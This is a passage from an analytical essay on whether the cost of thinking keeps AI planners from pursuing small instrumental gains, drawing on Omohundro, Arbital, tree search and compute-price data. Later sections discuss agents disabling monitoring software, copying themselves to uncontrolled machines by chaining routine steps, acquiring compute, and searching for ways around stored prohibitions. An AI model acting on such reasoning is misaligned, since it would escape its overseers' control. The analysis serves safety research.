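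The effect is different for an option that the agent either considers or ignores. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the camera is faulty in a way that no photograph from it could reveal. A second camera would settle the matter, and working out how to get one takes as much compute as one test. If using that compute lowers the agent's payoff by 10⁻⁵, the agent should never think about a second camera, because it could gain at most 10⁻⁶. If using it lowers the payoff by only 10⁻⁷, the agent should think about a second camera, and will get one if it finds an easy way. The same reduction that leads the agent to run two more tests can therefore also lead it to acquire new equipment.

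Only options near the threshold switch in this way. The agent already considered an option worth 10⁻³ before the change, and it still ignores one worth 10⁻⁹. Forecasting how much a planner's behaviour will change requires knowing how many instrumental options lie between the old and new thresholds, and nobody has a good estimate of that for any realistic task.

### Omohundro's rationally-shaped systems

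Cheaper compute can also change what kind of system is worth building. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, estimates that a perfectly rational agent with A possible actions and S possible sensations at each of N steps would need on the order of N·Sᴺ·Aᴺ computational steps to find its best action by direct calculation. With ten actions, ten sensations and ten steps, that comes to 10²¹, so real systems have to approximate.

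In work from 2012, he defined a *rationally-shaped* system as the best approximation that a given amount of computation allows. A perfectly rational designer, the *shaper*, picks a machine from a class C of limited machines. Each machine has a rule T for updating its internal state x after a sensation and a rule A for choosing an action in each state. The shaper looks for

argmax Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) · P(S₁, …, S_N | A(x₁), …, A(x_N)), over every (A, T) in C,

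where U is the shaper's utility function, P is its beliefs about which sensations would follow from the machine's actions, and the sum runs over all possible sequences of sensations. Like Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal program, the result comes from comparing whole designs. Omohundro wanted to know how the best design changes as C comes to include more powerful machines.

With almost no computation, the best machine takes the same action whatever happens. If the reward is at the left end of a corridor, it always moves left. With slightly more computation, it reacts directly to what it senses. On a grid, for example, it might detect which side of the centre it is on and move inwards. With more, it learns in simple ways, such as trying two levers for a while and then sticking with the one that gave more reward. With more still, it remembers past episodes, builds a model of its surroundings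 and deliberates. After that it reasons about its own reasoning, then redesigns itself, and finally has enough computation to be fully rational.

In his slides *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro places these designs along a curve of utility against computational resources. The curve never falls, because a machine can leave spare resources unused. He expects it to be concave in most cases, steep at first and flatter later, because a little computation captures the broad structure of an environment and more adds refinements. The shaper should keep adding computation until the slope of the curve equals the price of computation. When that price falls, the best machine uses more computation and may be of a different kind.

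He argues for the concave shape informally, and it can fail when the design changes. Suppose a machine that reacts directly uses 1 unit of compute per decision and scores 0.70, one that deliberates uses 100 units and scores 0.90, and no design in between is useful. Deliberating is the better design once a unit of compute costs less than about 0.002 points of score. Above that price, the best machine doesn't plan, so it considers no instrumental options, however large the gains, but just below it, the best machine may consider a great many.

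### Insects and the basic drives

Omohundro argues that the drives to protect oneself, acquire resources and be efficient apply to bounded systems almost as strongly as to fully rational ones, because these drives are so basic to achieving goals. His example is simple insects, which are expert at avoiding predators even though their actions are entirely pre-programmed.

The example supports part of the claim. A fly dodges a swatter without working out the benefits of staying alive, because natural selection did the equivalent of that work over enormous numbers of flies. The gain was large and came up all the time. So a system can pursue an instrumental gain without deliberating, and deliberation costs cannot rule out behaviour that the process shaping the system has built in.

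Insects are a poor model for whether a planner would notice a small or unusual gain, such as a novel way to get a little more computing power. A fly will keep hitting a closed window when the one beside it is open. Finding the opening would save its life, but its ancestors rarely encountered glass, so it has no built-in response to it.

Omohundro's definition also assumes that the shaper has unlimited computation, so it finds every useful trick without deliberation costs and only has to fit the best ones into a limited machine. Natural selection, companies and the procedures that train AI models do face deliberation costs, although they can spread them over every copy of a system and every occasion on which it acts.

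The claim fails for the simplest system in Omohundro's progression, a machine that always moves left, which does nothing to protect itself or gather resources. Omohundro allows for this in 2013, when he says that the problematic drives appear in "sufficiently powerful" systems. He also argues that a well-designed system divides each resource so that the last unit brings the same benefit wherever it goes, and therefore gives few resources to things that rarely matter and have little effect when they do. A plan to gain a little memory during an unusual task fits that description closely. By Omohundro's reasoning, we should expect bounded systems to have strong drives towards large, frequent gains and weak or no drives towards small, rare ones.

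### Compute as an instrumental gain

Omohundro adds that weaker systems, which cannot yet act fully on their motivations, will try to increase their resources until they can. Deliberation costs strengthen this argument. A planner with a fixed allowance loses f′(B) by diverting one unit of compute and would gain f′(B) from one extra unit. A planner with high deliberation costs therefore has a lot to gain from more compute.

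Suppose a planner has 100 units of compute, and its main plan is worth ln x if it spends x units on it. It could first spend 10 units investigating a scheme that might bring in another 100. If the scheme fails, the planner loses about 0.105 in value. Success would leave it about 0.75 better off than failure, so it should investigate if the chance of success is above 14%. If the planner starts with 10,000 units instead, a failed investigation loses it only about 0.001, but the 100 extra units are worth only about 0.01. The break-even chance therefore falls only to 10%, even though an extra unit of compute is worth a hundred times less.

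When a planner uses compute to look for more compute, the price of compute largely cancels out, because a higher price raises the value of what the planner might find by about as much as it raises the cost of looking. The planner should therefore investigate roughly whenever it expects to gain more units than it would use. This removes much of the force of the deliberation-cost reply for acquiring compute, one of the instrumental options that worry people most.

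The cancellation does not account for other kinds of loss. If the scheme also carries a risk of shutdown equivalent to a loss of 0.05, the planner with 100 units may still go ahead, but the planner with 10,000 should refuse because success would bring it only 0.01. Plentiful compute therefore weakens a planner's motive to get more of it by risky means, but makes the planner more likely to consider options that bring money, access or protection against interruption.

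The length of the task matters too. Spending 10 units to find a server that supplies one unit a day is worthwhile on a month-long task but not on a week-long one. Omohundro expects rational agents to acquire resources early because they can then use them for longer.

### Small differences in tree search

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays board games at a superhuman level, uses an explicit formula to divide its search among moves. We can use this formula to calculate how smaller gains start to matter as computation increases.

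Before the search starts, a neural network gives each move a *prior*, a rough first estimate of how likely it is to be a good one to play. The program then runs simulations of how the game might continue. Each one begins with the move that has the highest total of

Q(a) + c·π(a)·√N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the estimated value of move a so far, π(a) is its prior, N is the number of simulations already run, n(a) is the number that began with a, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior but few simulations. The program then chooses its move according to each move's share of the simulations.

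Engineers designed this formula by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that the resulting shares come close to solving a well-defined problem, which is to find the distribution y over moves that maximizes

Σ y(a)·Q(a) − λ_N·KL[π, y], with λ_N = c√N / (|A| + N).

|A| is the number of available moves, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y departs from the prior. In effect, the search gains by shifting towards better moves and incurs a penalty for leaving its first impression behind. The penalty weight λ_N resembles the information cost λ in rational inattention, except that it depends on the number of simulations. Once there are many of them, it shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the search relies more on what it has found and less on the prior.

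The exact solution gives each move the share λ_N·π(a) / (α − Q(a)), where α is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026), which builds on this result, describes the solution as the one that makes value plus bonus equal across all moves.

Suppose a familiar move has a prior of 99% and a slightly better alternative has a prior of 1%. With c = 1, the alternative's share is as follows.

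| Simulations | Rival better by 0.1 | Rival better by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 90% |

After 100 simulations, an advantage of 0.01 has hardly moved the rival's share from its prior. After a million, that advantage dominates. Detecting a difference a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many simulations, so if simulations become a hundred times cheaper and this kind of planner keeps its spending constant, it becomes sensitive to gains one-tenth the size. This assumes that the estimates Q are accurate, which a short search cannot guarantee. A move with a prior of zero gets no share however many simulations are run, much as an option with no exposure cannot be reached in Engh's model.

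Grill and colleagues compared the exact solution with the usual shares in MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that searches inside a learned model of its environment. On the Atari game Ms Pacman, which has at most 18 actions, both versions did worse with 5 simulations per step than with 50. The exact solution was clearly ahead with 5 simulations, but the two performed similarly from about 24. With few simulations, the usual shares only coarsely approximate the exact solution. If the exact solution stayed constant during the search, they could differ from it by at most (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N), which is 0.74 for 18 actions and 5 simulations and 0.25 for 50. The search would also need many simulations before it tried some actions even once.

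These programs choose from a complete list of moves, and their designers fix the number of simulations. The results are good evidence that small differences begin to affect choices as search grows, but they have little bearing on whether a planner would think of an unfamiliar kind of option.

### How fast the price is falling

Language models offer the best evidence about the price of thinking, because companies charge for them by the *token* and a model that reasons in writing uses tokens to do it. A token is a chunk of text about the length of a short word. Researchers agree that the price of a given ability has fallen, but their estimates of how fast differ by orders of magnitude.

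The research institute Epoch AI tracked the price per token of matching earlier models' scores on six benchmark tests over about three years. The price of matching OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold each year. Across all the scores it tracked, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI was less sure that those would continue.

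Newer models often use more tokens on the same question, so a price per token can exaggerate the saving. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) calculates the price of running a whole benchmark by multiplying token prices by the number of tokens each model used. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year among the most cost-effective models. There was too little data on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, to be sure that the price fell at all. On a set of hard science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for scores in the highest band but only 1.7-fold for scores in the lowest. If the same pattern holds for instrumental options, the cost of spotting one that takes ingenuity has been falling much faster than the cost of spotting an easy one.

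Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a far slower decline by tracking the posted price of a given level of capability across all the models on sale. Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues had looked mainly at the cheapest way of reaching a given score. Zhu estimated the capability of hundreds of models from 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), with all of the decline in 2025. Central estimates ranged from about 29% to 59% a year under other treatments of error in the capability scores and other choices of benchmarks. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, but the token counts for those calculations came from a single measurement in mid-2026.

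Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds rates close to Zhu's. Token prices halve in 1.10 years for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which means they fall about 47% and 36% a year. In September 2026, however, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI falls 13-fold a year. Zhu notes that a 2026 estimate of the same size, by Emberson and Roodman, concerns the cost of completing tasks, and that the per-task data in *The Price of Intelligence* cover too few of the relevant models to test that estimate.

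The disagreement matters for the deliberation-cost reply because the rates imply very different times for planning costs to fall a hundredfold, the drop that made two more tests and a second camera worthwhile for Bostrom's agent.

| Estimate | What it follows | Annual fall | Time to a hundredfold fall at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | matching GPT-4 on science questions | 40-fold | 15 months |
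| Epoch AI, September 2026 | the price of AI | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | running a benchmark at a given score | 5- to 10-fold | 2 to 3 years |
| Zhu | a given capability, all models on sale | 40% | 9 years |
| Zhu | the same models over time | 7% | 66 years |

Working out whether a spare server would help with an errand is roughly equally difficult from year to year, so the price of reaching a given score is probably the best guide to what it costs, at least for a planner that can pass the question to the cheapest adequate model. The last row applies to a planner that stays on one model for years. Zhu found that the prices of existing models barely changed and that the gains came when new models were released at prices similar to those of the models they surpassed. Such a planner would become more willing to consider small gains when its owner replaced the model, in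 jumps a year or more apart.

### Where the savings go

A planner may have more options to consider by the time examining each one takes less computation. With 10 tools, it can form 100,000 five-step plans. With 25 tools, it can form nearly 10 million, so even if examining each plan took a hundredth of the computation, examining them all would take about as much as before. Using the structure of a problem can reduce the number of options again. Grill and colleagues tested their method on a simulated running cheetah with six controls, each with five settings, which allows 15,625 combinations. They handled the controls separately, which cut the effective number of actions to 30.

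Having more options lowers the share that a planner considers, but it need not lower the number. If the planner can buy compute at a fixed price, an option that was worth considering among 100,000 is still worth considering among 10 million, unless one of the new options does the same job better. If the planner has a fixed amount of compute, considering the new options leaves less for the rest, so any other option must offer a larger expected gain to be worth considering.

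Deadlines are a firmer limit, because cheaper compute doesn't make a model think faster. If considering an option uses compute worth 0.01 and delays the plan enough to lose another 0.04, a hundredfold fall in the price of compute reduces the total loss only from 0.05 to 0.0401, or about a fifth. The planner can use the cheaper compute to run copies of itself that examine several options at once, but copies don't shorten a chain of reasoning in which each step needs the result of the one before.

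As inference (running a trained model) has become cheaper, people have so far used much of it for harder tasks. Gundlach and colleagues find that, while the price of a given score was falling, the price of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They explain that if inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as much of it, the best result costs ten times more. The philosopher Toby Ord expects inference costs to remain a burden, because the newer kind of training, reinforcement learning, helps models mainly by letting them make good use of longer outputs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast and that the data on reinforcement learning are thin. Total spending is rising. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest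 work*, the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. These figures cover a whole company, so they are weak evidence about any single planner, but they suggest that more compute is still worth using in its main applications.

If those uses keep absorbing compute, a planner still gives up a lot by diverting some of it to a small instrumental option. But harder tasks also raise the stakes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes the rise in cost per task to models completing longer tasks. It estimates that frontier models complete the tasks at which they succeed half the time for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, a share that has not risen as the models have improved. Suppose a person would charge £10,000 for a task, the result is worth at least as much, and the model's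 compute costs £300. An instrumental option that improves the result by 1% is worth at least £100, enough to pay for a third more compute. A planner that could buy the extra compute should look for such options even after putting most of its cheaper compute into the task. It would have reason to ignore them if its compute were fixed and using that compute on the task itself improved the result more.

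## When useful steps are stored and reused

Most of the calculations so far have assigned the whole cost of considering an option to a single task. But a planner can evaluate a step once, store it, and reuse it in later plans without evaluating it again. Such a step is a *stored plan part*. Storage lowers the deliberation cost per use even when the price of compute stays the same, and it matters most for steps that many tasks share.

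### Spreading one evaluation over many uses

Suppose evaluating a step costs F, retrieving it for a later task costs r, and each use gains g before retrieval. If the planner uses the step n times, storing it pays when

n(g − r) > F.

Let F = 1 be the deliberation cost of evaluating a step once, g = 0.01 the gain from each use, and r = 0.001 the amount lost to retrieving it from storage. On a single task, the planner would give up 1 to gain 0.01, so it will ignore the step, as the deliberation-cost reply predicts. But if the planner stores the step and reuses it, each use gains 0.009 after retrieval, and the total gain exceeds F by the 112th use. For a step used n times, the smallest gain per use that makes it worth storing is r + F/n.

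| Number of uses (n) | Smallest gain worth storing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.001 |
| 10 | 0.101 |
| 100 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.00101 |

When a step is used only a few times, nearly all of the threshold comes from evaluating it. As uses increase, the threshold falls toward the part that comes from retrieval but can't go below it. The uses can be spread across machines, so if a thousand copies of a program read from the same store, the step can be worth evaluating even if each copy needs it only once.

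The planner usually has to decide whether to evaluate a step before it knows whether the step works. If the chance that it works is one in ten, the planner needs to expect 1,112 uses, instead of 112, to justify the evaluation. Stored steps also go out of date. If each use carries a 1% chance that the step permanently stops working, the planner can expect only about 100 uses, worth 0.9 in total, so it shouldn't evaluate the step, however many tasks lie ahead.

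Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia-style article, suggests that agents with most goals would benefit from thinking about technology early, to "amortize your invention over more uses". In the example, a planner gains 3.5 by evaluating the step now if it has 500 tasks left, but loses 0.1 if it has only 100. So we should expect a planner to look for small instrumental gains mainly at the start of a long run of work, and to stop looking near the end.

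### Why convergent steps have many uses

Arbital calls a class of strategies convergent if, for most goals with a compact description, the best strategy an agent could find lies in that class. The article makes "most" more precise by considering goals written as computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long, excluding those that are too hard to compute with, and requiring that at least 90% of the rest favour the class. It describes the 90% threshold as arbitrary.

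This definition compares different agents with different goals, so it doesn't directly show that any one agent will use a step repeatedly. But a planner with a large goal pursues it through many smaller tasks, each with its own goal. A system that runs a company orders stock, drafts contracts and repairs software. A step that helps with most goals should help with most of these tasks, so n is close to the number of tasks the system performs. If a planner fetches one coffee and then stops, n is 1, no matter how convergent the step is.

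Convergence doesn't guarantee a large g. According to Arbital, a convergent step also has to be better than the alternatives, not just better than nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. A broad class of steps, such as "acquire resources", will be the best choice for more tasks than a narrow one, such as "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes".

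One thought about a broad class of options can still change how a planner treats many narrow ones. Suppose that searching for spare computing power lowers a planner's utility by 0.05 per task, and that on some tasks the search finds a gain of 1. The planner guesses that this happens on 2% of tasks, so it never searches. A wider investigation that lowers utility by 1 would show that the true figure is 8%. Searching would then raise utility by 0.03 per task on average, which would make up for the investigation after 34 tasks. The planner can't know the result beforehand, but with 10,000 tasks ahead, the investigation is worthwhile if the chance of this result is above 1 in 300. The planner would still have to find a particular server each time, because it can't work out where a server is from how often searches succeed.

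*Instrumental pressure*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, uses the term for the way a useful event raises the expected utility of every plan that includes it, even if the planner never chooses one of those plans. This explains why a planner might search for strategies in the first place. In its example, a paperclip maximizer could make 1,000 paperclips out of a human body but loses 1,000,000 units of utility if it kills anyone. The total of −999,000 rules the plan out, but the 1,000 still counts in its favour, so there is pressure to search for a way to get the material without the penalty.

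The entry doesn't include the resources used by that search. Suppose the search has a 1% chance of finding a method that yields 900 paperclips per person, and uses up resources worth 50 paperclips. If the method would work on only one person, the expected gain is 9 paperclips, so the machine should drop the idea. If it would work on six or more people, the expected gain is at least 54, which exceeds the 50 used. Reuse can therefore give the machine a reason to search when a single use would not.

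### Routines that a planner treats as single moves

Storage can also make planning itself easier. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extend Markov decision processes to cover courses of action that last for many steps. They call these "options", but *routine* avoids a clash with the wider sense of "option" used so far. A routine has three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent can start it
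- a policy, which picks the actions while it runs
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

One of their examples is a mobile robot that docks with its battery charger. The robot can start the docking routine whenever the charger is in sight, and the routine ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. Electricity is useful for almost any goal the robot could have, so this routine is a stored instrumental option.

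Sutton and colleagues show that standard planning methods can use routines interchangeably with single actions. A job that takes 12 steps, with 4 possible actions at each, has about 17 million possible sequences. If three stored routines of four steps each can complete the job, a planner that chooses among the 4 actions and 3 routines has only 7³ = 343 sequences of three moves to examine.

Sutton and colleagues also show that an agent can interrupt a stored routine partway, using the values it computed while planning, and that it then does better than it had planned.

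People seem to divide up tasks in a way that saves planning. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, give the example of someone who wants to go from work to the post office and has never made that journey. It may be easier to go by way of a familiar café, since planning the two halves takes less effort than planning the whole. They value a set of subgoals Z by

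V(Z) = Σ p(s, g)·V_Z(s, g),

where p(s, g) is how often the person has to get from s to g. V_Z(s, g) is the value of the best plan that may pass through the subgoals, after subtracting both the length of the route and the time taken to plan it. A subgoal earns its place by its usefulness over the whole range of journeys, much as a convergent step does over a range of goals.

Their experiment had 806 participants and used 30 networks of eight locations each. Participants first made 30 longer journeys, seeing only the connections from wherever they were, and then said which locations they would use as subgoals. The best predictor of their choices was *betweenness centrality*, a measure of how often a location lies on the shortest routes between other places. For example, if a building has two wings of four rooms, and each room opens onto the others in its wing and onto a hallway joining the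 wings, the hallway lies on the shortest route for 16 of the 28 pairs of rooms, and no room lies on the shortest route between two others. Correa and colleagues' model predicted people's choices less well than betweenness centrality, but better than the rival theories that also derive subgoals from what would be best for the planner.

The evidence is limited because participants reported their subgoals after the journeys, and the instructions had suggested that setting subgoals might help. The model also plans every journey afresh, so it doesn't count what a person would save by remembering the way to the café. Correa and colleagues note that searching for the best subgoals by brute force takes more computation than solving the task. A planner therefore needs either to reuse the subgoals across many tasks or to find them with less computation, which learning may make possible. According to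 *Learning to Decompose*, neural networks that learn to navigate graphs also develop human-like subgoal preferences.

### Which options come to mind

Before a planner can use a stored step, the step has to come up as a candidate. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) studied how this happens in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, which reports nine experiments with 3,972 people. A *context-specific value* comes from working out what an action would do in the present situation, and a *cached value* is a stored average of how well the action has turned out before. They hypothesize that people use cached values to bring a few candidates to mind and context-specific values to choose among them.

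In the first experiment, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and couldn't eat anything with seeds, anything moist or anything that needed much chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, and then listed every food that had come to mind, including those they had rejected at once. They generally liked 66% of these foods more than average, but only 49% were better than average for someone with those restrictions. Of the foods they chose, 85% were better than average for the situation.

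In three later experiments, past value had no connection to present usefulness. Participants learned to associate each month of the year with between 1 and 12 points. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and the researchers told them that the earlier points were irrelevant to this task. Months worth more points still came to mind more often. The effect was modest but appeared in all three experiments. The points had no detectable influence on which month people chose from those they had thought of.

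Stored value even brought unhelpful options to mind. In another experiment, some participants had to name the meal they would *least* like someone to cook for them, and others the meal they would like most. Liked foods came to mind in the first group over six times as often as disliked foods did in the second.

All of this evidence relies on people's memory of what they were thinking. In the food experiments, the researchers also couldn't tell which foods people knew about but never considered.

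Morris and colleagues used a simulation to show why the arrangement makes sense. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action takes 1 unit, carrying one out takes 25, and looking up a cached value takes no time. An agent that evaluates every action first has time to act only once, while one that always follows its cached values can act 41 times but often chooses badly. An agent that evaluates just the five actions with the highest cached values before each choice can act about 34 times. Unless past value predicted present value perfectly, the best number of actions to evaluate before each choice was between 2 and 12.

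If AI planners generate candidates in a similar way, whether they consider an instrumental step depends more on how well it has worked before than on its value for the current task. A step that has worked before comes to mind with almost no effort, even on tasks where it is useless, while an untried step has no cached value to bring it to mind. How often a step has been used seems to matter less. In one of the food experiments, how much people liked a food was nearly three times as strong a predictor of whether it came to mind as how often they ate it.

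### When stored routines cost more than they save

AI researchers have known since the 1980s that storing routines can slow a program down. They call this the *utility problem*, a term associated with Steven Minton's work on planning programs that learned from experience. Before a program can use a routine, it has to check whether the routine fits the situation, and the check takes time even when the routine doesn't fit. With a large enough collection, the checks can take more time than the routines save.

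The formula needs only a small change to allow for this. If a step helps on a share q of tasks, but the planner checks for it on all N of them, storing it pays when

N(qg − r) > F.

With g = 0.01 and r = 0.001 as before, q must be above 10% for a stored step to be worth keeping. A step that helps on 5% of tasks loses 0.0005 per task, so the loss grows with the number of tasks. The step might still be worth keeping if the planner had a quick way of telling which tasks it suits.

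Unneeded routines also widen the search. If none of the three routines in the 12-step example had fitted the job, the planner would have faced 7¹² sequences instead of 4¹², 825 times as many. Sutton and colleagues don't claim to have a remedy, and say their results hold whatever approach one takes to the utility problem.

Developers of language-model agents now face a similar difficulty. Agents can use *skills*, folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that they read when a task seems to call for them. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million publicly available skills. In the large sample they could download, the typical instruction file is about 1,200 tokens long, which gives some idea of how much an agent reads when it retrieves a skill.

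Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 professional tasks, with and without skills that people had written and vetted. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was 19.0 points on tasks with two or three skills and 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. Skills written to document everything about a subject added 0.7 points.

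For three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills and then attempt the task with only those. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than when the same agents had no skills. This is close to the case where n = 1, because the agent has no later tasks over which to spread the effort of writing. Li and colleagues attribute part of the drop to this, since writing the skills displaced work on the task. But they also found that agents sometimes never opened the skills they had written, or followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded.

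The people who wrote the vetted skills had already done the evaluation, so the agents only had to retrieve the result. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) used 84 of the same tasks and a collection of 34,198 real skills to measure how much of the benefit remains when retrieval is harder. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026.

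| What the agent had to do | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Read all the vetted skills, as instructed | 55.4% |
| Decide which of the vetted skills to read | 51.2% |
| Pick them out from among irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| Find them in the whole collection | 40.1% |
| Make do with the collection after the researchers removed the vetted skills | 38.4% |
| Work without skills | 35.4% |

Most of the gain disappeared, even though the useful skills were available in the first four rows. Two weaker models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse with the collection that lacked the vetted skills than with no skills, by 2.0 and 0.8 points. With about 250 attempts, those differences could be chance, and so could Claude's remaining gain of 3 points.

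Liu and colleagues recovered much of the loss by having the agent rewrite the skills it had found to suit the task. This worked only when the skills were already reasonably relevant. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work, finding and rewriting skills raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 65.5%. But the agent has to deliberate again on every task to rewrite the skills, and storing them was supposed to avoid that.

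Better management of the store also helps. *SkillOS* (2026) trained a small model to manage the collection of skills that an agent builds up from experience. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, this raised the agent's success rate to 61.2%, compared with 55.7% for the best rival method. The small model also managed the skills better than a much more powerful model without this training. So the number of skills a planner can usefully keep is likely to rise as planners learn to manage them.

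Most of these skills cover tasks such as downloading river-level data, so the results are evidence about whether storing steps is worthwhile in general. They don't show which instrumental steps an agent would store.

### Routine steps and drastic ones

Backing up files and asking for access to a folder are instrumental options that come up constantly and help on a large share of tasks. The planner also soon finds out whether they worked. Steps like these can pass the 112-use mark within days, so deliberation costs give a busy planner little reason to neglect them. Many are harmless, and a planner's owner will often want them.

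Once a planner has stored such a step, it may use it even on tasks where it doesn't help. As with the spare server, if the step's average gain is positive and checking each task would take too much effort, the planner does best to take the step every time.

In Arbital's account of convergence, a planner takes an instrumental step only when the step serves its goal, like Bostrom's people filing tax returns or a good chess program that sacrifices a pawn whenever that leads to checkmate. But a planner that saves thought by reusing steps without checking them has acquired something more like a drive. Arbital accepts that this can happen, since natural selection gave people curiosity as a motive in its own right. Training can also have this effect. If a system does better whenever its programmers give it more computing power, training may reinforce whatever behaviour led them to do so, even if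 the system never works out why that helped.

Storage doesn't help with drastic steps, such as disabling the software that monitors the planner or copying the planner to a machine its owner doesn't control. A planner might need such a step once, if ever, and can't try it out a few times first. It has no record of success to bring the idea to mind, and the evaluation is probably long. With n = 1, the earlier sections' case for ignoring the step is unchanged.

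Planners can weaken this protection by sharing what they find. If 10,000 independent tasks each carry a 1-in-10,000 chance that the planner considers some drastic option, there is a 63% chance that at least one planner does. If that planner records its conclusion where the others can read it, the others know about the gain, and their only remaining deliberation cost is retrieving the record.

Drastic plans may consist largely of routine parts. Sutton and colleagues point out that an agent can run two routines in sequence and treat the result as a new routine. A software agent might reasonably store ordinary routines for renting a server, copying a folder and starting a program on another machine. Together, these come close to a method for the agent to copy itself elsewhere. If the whole plan takes 30 basic steps with ten choices at each, a planner working from scratch has 10³⁰ possible sequences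 to consider. A planner with a library of 100 routines, three of which do the job in the right order, has a million. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that picking the right three may still be hard, but a store of harmless routines reduces the computation needed to work out a harmful plan.

### Stored prohibitions

A planner can also store a decision not to think about something. Suppose evaluating a candidate plan takes 0.02 units of effort and checking it against a list of forbidden types takes 0.001. If the list removes a fifth of the candidates, it saves an average of 0.003 units per candidate, and any list that removes more than 5% of them saves effort. A planner that rations its thinking therefore has a reason of its own to keep a list of the types of plan it would nearly always reject.

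Designers could also install such a list. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* raises this possibility when it mentions filtering the plans an AI considers. Such a filter doesn't depend on the plan's gain being small, and it doesn't weaken when compute gets cheaper. A LessWrong entry makes a similar point about a system that uses a fixed rule, instead of calculating expected utility, to choose which questions to think about. If the rule excludes searching for ways around a penalty, the system may contain nothing that corresponds to pressure to search for them. The entry is cautious about relying on this, because such pressures can arise even in systems that don't appear to choose by consequences.

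How well a prohibition holds also depends on how the list describes the forbidden plans. According to Arbital, if designers rule out one undesirable strategy, the planner's new favourite may be the most similar strategy they didn't rule out. Deliberation costs affect how readily the planner finds that strategy. If the workaround would save a little effort on a single errand, the planner may reasonably return to its second-best plan without searching. If the prohibition hinders thousands of tasks, one search could save many times the effort it takes, even when the saving on each task is tiny.

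## Whether current AI systems ration their thinking this way

Language models that reason in writing have a deliberation cost, since the text they produce while thinking is billed. Many also have a *reasoning budget*, a setting or limit that governs how much text they may use to think before they answer or act. This makes them a good test of step 3 of the deliberation-cost reply, in which a planner considers an option only when it expects the improvement to exceed the cost. If the models think mostly where it helps, the reply may describe how they treat small instrumental gains. If they think at length whether or not it helps, we can infer little from the cost of their thinking about which gains they will overlook.

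### Long answers to easy questions

Early reasoning models often thought too much. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Chen and colleagues that such models used far more tokens than ordinary language models on simple arithmetic, with almost no gain in accuracy. The paper also shows that extra reasoning can make answers worse. In its simplest test, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probability statements or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, was right almost every time without reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. In another version of the test, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, chose how long to reason. With five irrelevant statements in the prompt, it was right in 70% of its shortest attempts and 30% of its longest.

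In these cases, the extra thinking made answers worse on average, even ignoring the time and computation it used. Callaway and colleagues' method for estimating the value of a computation assumes that this never happens. But Gema and colleagues designed these questions to provoke the problem. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high when the models reasoned for longer.

### Training a model to price its reasoning

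De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, tried to correct overthinking by charging a model for its reasoning during training. They adapted Russell and Wefald's value of computation into a reward for each chain of reasoning z:

R = ln π(y | z, x) − ln π(y | x) − γ·l(z).

Here x is the question, y is the correct answer, π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, l(z) is the length of the reasoning in tokens, and γ is the penalty per token. If the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, the first two terms come to ln 4, or about 1.39. With the γ of 0.1 that De Sabbata and colleagues used, that offsets the penalty for about 14 tokens.

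The trained models reasoned for much longer than that, because the training procedure compares chains of reasoning with one another and not with an immediate answer. The model wrote four chains for each question, and the researchers trained it on those with above-average rewards, repeating this for five rounds. A long chain could therefore be selected for training if the other three had lower rewards.

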